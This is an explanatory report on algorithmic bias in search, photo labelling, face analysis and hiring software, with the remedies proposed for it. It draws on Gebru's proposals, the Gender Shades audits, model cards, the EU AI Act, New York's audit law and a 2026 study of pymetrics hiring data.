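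Noble sometimes goes further than this argument allows. *Schools Shouldn’t Trust Google Search Because It Reinforces Racism, Researcher Argues* (Herold, 2018) quotes her comparing Google to "a catalogue of advertisements" in an interview. Google sells advertisements, but companies can't simply buy a place in the ordinary results beneath them. They influence those results more indirectly, by paying specialists to help them rank higher. One page of results also can't show how much of the problem came from commercial pressure, users' clicks or what was already on the web.

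In *Search Engines, White Ignorance, and the Social Epistemology of Technology*, the philosopher Habgood-Coote doubts that algorithmic bias is the right description of racist search results. Building on another of Noble's ideas, he treats them as part of a wider social system that keeps white people ignorant about race. On this view, correcting the ranking would leave most of the problem in place.

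In 2020 Leon Yin and Aaron Sankin of The Markup found the same association in Google's Keyword Planner, a tool that suggests search terms to advertisers. Most of its suggestions for "Black girls", "Latina girls" and "Asian girls" were pornographic, while "White girls" produced no suggestions at all. Google removed the terms and said its filters had failed. This comparison is more informative than Noble's original search because only the group changed.

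### Jacky Alciné and the gorilla label

On 28 June 2015 the web developer Jacky Alciné found that Google's new photo app, which sorted pictures automatically by content, had correctly recognised his brother's graduation but labelled pictures of him and a friend at a concert "gorillas". Alciné complained on Twitter, and Google dealt with the label within 14 hours, according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015).

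Snow's part in that programme is uncertain, so nothing in its text can safely be treated as Snow's own view. The accompanying article doesn't mention Snow, and the credits on WNYC Studios' *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* list only the host, Manoush Zomorodi, and the musicians. The mix of topics on WNYC's list of Snow's appearances fits a behind-the-scenes role better than that of a guest expert.

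The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Zomorodi that people would have to explain such mistakes to the machine, which would take "thousands or millions of examples". Image software learns which patterns of pixels go with which label. Mistaking a person for an ape is a far worse error than mistaking a dog for a wolf, but the training treats the two alike unless developers build in the difference.

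The WNYC programme returned to the case two years later in *AI Learns from Us. So It Learns Bias* (2017), which blamed programmers' unconscious biases. Two former Google employees later gave The New York Times a more direct explanation, that the company had trained the software on too few photographs of Black people.

Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry" and promised longer-term fixes. More than two years later, Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported that one of those fixes was to delete gorillas and some other primates from the app's vocabulary. Wired uploaded photographs of the animals and searched for them. Searches for the blocked words returned nothing, although related terms such as "zoo" and "jungle" brought up the pictures, as Gizmodo described.

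Blocking a word keeps the app from ever using it as an insult again, but it doesn't help the software recognise dark-skinned faces, and it makes any remaining confusion harder for users to notice. Google stopped the offensive label within a day, but the block was still there eight years later, when The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) found that Google and Apple still feared repeating the mistake.

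### Hiring and health

Snow's known articles contain very little about bias in hiring or health care. Neither is the main subject of any of the five pieces from 2017 and 2018. The closest of the 2025 headlines on QOSHE is for a Fast Company article about schools and employers that expect people to be "AI literate", which concerns workers' skills rather than hiring software.

Hiring was also difficult to investigate because vendors and employers hold the data. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of 4 million applications to 156 employers, all assessed by one vendor's algorithms. Their study is the source of the figure that one in four applications from Black job seekers went to positions with legally suspect disparities. For Asian applicants, the share was about 15%.

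Earlier research had pooled a vendor's results across positions and found little disparity. Suppose an algorithm passes 20% of Black and 40% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 40% of Black and 20% of white applicants for office jobs. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two kinds of job, the pooled rate is 30% for both groups and the software looks fair. The researchers found the disparities only when they examined each position separately, which no reporter could have done in 2018 without the vendor's records.

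## What remedies did Snow's sources propose, and what became of them?

The February 2018 interview with Timnit Gebru contains the fullest set of remedies in Snow's articles. Developers have since widely, though unevenly, adopted two of them, testing a system on each group separately and publishing notes on its data and flaws. The European Union has banned some uses of AI, which Gebru also suggested, but women and Black researchers are still scarce in the field. Compulsory audits came later. New York City was the first place to try them and has enforced them badly.

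### Gebru's five proposals

MIT Technology Review asked Gebru how to counteract bias. Her answers come to five proposals:

- Collect more varied data, and label it by race, gender and age.
- Use those labels for subgroup testing, which means measuring a system's accuracy separately for each group.
- Publish the recommended uses, pitfalls and biases of every dataset and model, so that a start-up building on someone else's work knows what it is getting.
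- Set standards for each task, such as a minimum accuracy, and say which tasks are unsuitable for machine learning at present.
- Bring more varied people into AI research.

Gebru didn't expect better data to eliminate bias, however carefully developers collected it. "You cannot have a data set that perfectly samples the whole world," she said.

Collecting more data also raises privacy concerns. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million labelled photographs meant to make face-analysis software fairer. NBC News then reported that the pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr and that the people in them had not agreed to this use. Gebru had already raised concerns about surveillance when discussing her own work with Street View images.

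### Gender Shades

The best-known example of subgroup testing is *Gender Shades* (2018), a face-analysis study that Gebru and Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab presented the same month as the interview. Existing test collections showed mostly light-skinned people, so the two researchers gathered portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and sorted them by gender and by skin type on a six-step scale. They ran the portraits through gender-classification programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++.

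IBM's program misjudged 34.7% of darker-skinned women, 12% of darker-skinned men, 7.1% of lighter-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men, or about 12% of everyone tested. That average depends heavily on who is in the test. If a collection were 60% lighter-skinned men, 20% lighter-skinned women, 15% darker-skinned men and 5% darker-skinned women, the same program would get only about 5% of the faces wrong, less than half its original error rate.

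Testing by skin type alone would also have missed much of the problem. Face++ misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.7% of darker-skinned men.

People often quote the result as 34.7% against 0.8%, as Halmi does in *Role Models in AI*, an interview with Gebru for the education nonprofit AI4ALL. Those are the highest error rates for darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men, but they come from different systems, IBM's and Face++'s respectively. Halmi also calls the software facial recognition, although it classified faces by gender and did not identify anyone.

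The companies reacted quickly. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not tested, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. This suggests that public criticism of named companies prompted the improvement, although Amazon and Kairos had no earlier results to show whether they had improved too. IBM left the general facial recognition business in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would remove gender guessing from its face service.

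The 2018 error rates are therefore out of date. The more serious concern now is software that matches a face to an identity, because a false match can lead police to the wrong person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 such algorithms. Many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, though some of the most accurate had far smaller gaps.

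Some products still have large gaps in error rates between groups. In December 2025, Britain's National Physical Laboratory published tests of software that police use to search a national database. At a low match threshold, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women. A stricter threshold reduces these errors but misses more genuine matches.

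### Labels for data and models

Gebru told the magazine she was working on ways to make companies disclose more, and *Datasheets for Datasets* came out about a month later. She and six colleagues borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its properties and limits. Gebru knew the practice from designing analogue circuits at Apple. A datasheet records why someone made a dataset, whom it covers, how the data were collected, whether people consented and which uses to avoid.

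*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues, extended the idea to finished models. A model card lists a model's intended uses and its accuracy by subgroup, including combinations such as darker-skinned women, so completing one requires subgroup testing.

Model cards became widely used, but they are often incomplete. Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 of them on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in *What's documented in AI?* (2024). Developers usually filled in the section on training and were least likely to complete those on limitations, test results and environmental impact.

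The largest companies now publish long "system cards" with their main models, but these deal more with dangerous abilities than with who is in the training data. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about.

The law has begun to require some disclosure. Since August 2025, EU rules have required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to describe their datasets, including whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. Neither requires developers to disclose which groups the data underrepresent, which was Gebru's main concern.

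The EU's AI Act goes further and will require developers of "high-risk" systems, including hiring software, to check their data for bias. This requirement was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed it to December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The same Act comes closest to Gebru's list of tasks to avoid. Since February 2025 it has banned software that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medicine and safety. It also bans using only a profile or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. A tool like COMPAS might fall outside that ban because it also uses criminal records and advises a judge instead of replacing one. The Act doesn't include the numerical standards Gebru wanted, since it sets no minimum accuracy for particular tasks.

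### Who builds the systems

The January 2018 article was also about diversity. Snow cited researcher Hanna Wallach's estimate that women made up 13.5% of people in machine learning, and company reports that women made up 20% of engineers at Google and Facebook. Snow still saw reason to believe things were "looking up for 2018", because women headed three prominent new groups.

The three groups had different purposes. The Partnership on AI, which Snow calls "Partnership for AI", was a consortium of companies such as Apple, Facebook and Microsoft, and had just hired Terah Lyons, a former White House adviser, to run it. AI Now, led by Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, wanted engineers to work with the people who would use their systems, such as doctors. AI4ALL taught AI to high school students at Stanford and Berkeley and was about to expand to four more universities.

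Only AI4ALL dealt directly with who enters the field, and its cofounder Olga Russakovsky was less hopeful than Snow about the year ahead. She expected change to come with "the next wave of students". Her caution was sensible, since the head of an advocacy group has no power over what companies build. The digital rights organisation Access Now left the Partnership on AI in 2020, saying it had not seen the group change its corporate members' behaviour.

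Gebru had more personal evidence from the 2016 conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, then known as NIPS, where she counted six Black people among an estimated 8,500 attendees. Her count was informal and may have missed some people, but even if she saw only one in ten of the Black attendees, they made up less than 1% of the crowd. She soon expanded a small mailing list into Black in AI.

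Some obstacles had little to do with hiring. Gebru told Halmi that half of Ethiopians who apply for a US or British visa are refused, so the choice of conference city excludes people. She also saw early signs of progress, such as Cornell admitting several Black students to its doctoral programmes after Black in AI encouraged them to apply.

More recent figures suggest slow change at best. The think tank Interface analysed about 1.6 million AI professionals in 2024 and found that women made up 22% of them and held under 14% of senior executive roles. Interface and Wallach define the field too differently for their percentages to show growth. Figures on race are scarcer and older. According to Stanford's AI Index, 2.4% of new US-resident AI PhDs in 2019 were Black.

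Gebru argued for diversity mainly because researchers don't work on problems they have never encountered and may not even know exist. *Gender Shades* is a good example, because Buolamwini began the research after face-detection software failed to find her face until she put on a white mask. A few such cases show that personal experience can lead researchers to a problem, but they don't establish how often it does.

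There is little evidence on whether varied teams build fairer systems. In *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (2020), Bo Cowgill and colleagues had about 400 AI engineers write programs to predict people's maths performance. Biased training data caused most of the biased predictions. Programs by women and minority engineers were no less biased than the rest. However, engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved accuracy. This gives some support to mixed teams, but it comes from one experiment on one artificial task, and the engineers worked alone.

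Researchers who notice a problem also need the freedom to report it. MIT Technology Review reported that Google forced Gebru out as co-lead of its ethical AI team in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google maintained that she had resigned. More than 2,600 Google employees signed a petition against her removal. Gebru later founded the independent Distributed AI Research Institute, according to Scientific American.

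### New York's audit law

Most of Gebru's proposals rely on companies to examine themselves. A 2021 New York City law instead made audits of hiring software mandatory, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. None of Snow's known articles covers this law or the 2026 hiring study.

Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to "substantially assist or replace" decisions on hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor compares selection rates by race and gender. The law doesn't require the tool to pass, and it leaves much of the audit method unspecified. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of AI auditing, notes that auditors largely decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

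Few employers posted the required audits or notices. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators look for them. Of 267 employers, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if it outweighs or overrides other considerations, so an employer can decide that its software only advises and is therefore exempt. Wright and colleagues also suspected that employers hold back bad results, because a published audit showing bias could be used against them in a discrimination suit. Lawyers might reasonably tell a client that breaking Local Law 144 is safer than publishing such an audit.

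The city did little to change that calculation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reported that in a review of 32 companies, the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations where the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one. Enforcement may get tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told employers in November to expect a more aggressive department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, though the warning was about the department's work in general.

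Even a published audit can reveal very little. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) passed a hiring platform from Harver based on data from 285 applicants, only 12 of them Asian. The platform selected 92.6% of men and 85% of women, an impact ratio of 0.92, well above the four-fifths threshold. It therefore rejected 15% of women, about twice the 7.4% rate for men. The gap could be due to chance in such a small sample, but a test based on selection rates will seldom flag a tool that passes nearly everyone. BABL AI stated that it had not certified the system as "bias-free".

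### The 2026 hiring study

Bommasani and colleagues could examine one vendor, pymetrics, much more closely. Their data cover applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics, which Harver now owns, has applicants play up to 16 online games, rather than submit a résumé, to measure traits such as appetite for risk. A model compares their play with that of at least 50 current employees in the role, and it recommends 58% of applicants for the average position. Employers receive about 2,400 applications per position and rarely consider applicants the model doesn't recommend.

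The researchers flagged a position if it broke the four-fifths rule for a group and the gap was statistically significant. Some of the hundreds of positions would fail by chance, so they also applied a stricter test that limits false alarms. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 failed (10.6%). Without the stricter test, 136 would have failed. For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 positions failed.

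About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one position that failed for their group. If the models had recommended every group at the top group's rate in the flagged positions, about 11,500 more applications from Black candidates and 29,300 more from Asian candidates would have advanced.

The games include no questions about race, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before using it. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* that she suspects behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people inflate balloons, and someone close to poverty may be cautious for reasons unrelated to the job. She stressed that the study has no causal evidence.

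The study is also limited because about 60% of applicants gave no race. The researchers couldn't tell who would have done the job well. A gap this large can justify an investigation, but it isn't necessarily illegal. They also applied an American standard to worldwide data in which London was the most common city.

Screening by people can be unfair too. An earlier experiment with fictitious résumés found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions, though its method was too different for a direct comparison. HR Dive also cites a 2020 MIT working paper, which found that well-designed algorithms could improve the diversity and quality of the applicants selected.

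The study's other main finding is that the software rejects more people everywhere they apply than would be expected if each position's decisions were independent. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each position independently turned down 42% of applicants, the share would be about 3%. The real figure was also well above the researchers' own baseline, which used each position's actual rejection rate. They attribute the excess to many employers relying on one vendor, which reuses a person's game results for 330 days.

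Their comparison doesn't fully support that explanation. In the experiment with fictitious résumés, rejections were close to independent, but those résumés were designed to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and a weak one might be rejected by every employer even if each used a different method.

Harver did not respond when Lichtenberg asked for comment. The closest thing to a reply is an audit from July 2025, ten months before the study came out. In pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, the company reported that Black applicants had the highest selection rate of any large group in 2024, at 59%, and concluded that its assessments are fair. Harver ran the tests itself, and BABL AI checked them. The models may have improved since 2022, but the audit pooled every position, and the researchers' older data also pass when pooled.

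In its guidance, New York appears to tell auditors to pool data this way. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to require results for each position, and legislators to consider giving researchers a right to vendors' data. The team had access only because pymetrics volunteered it, and they fear their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same.
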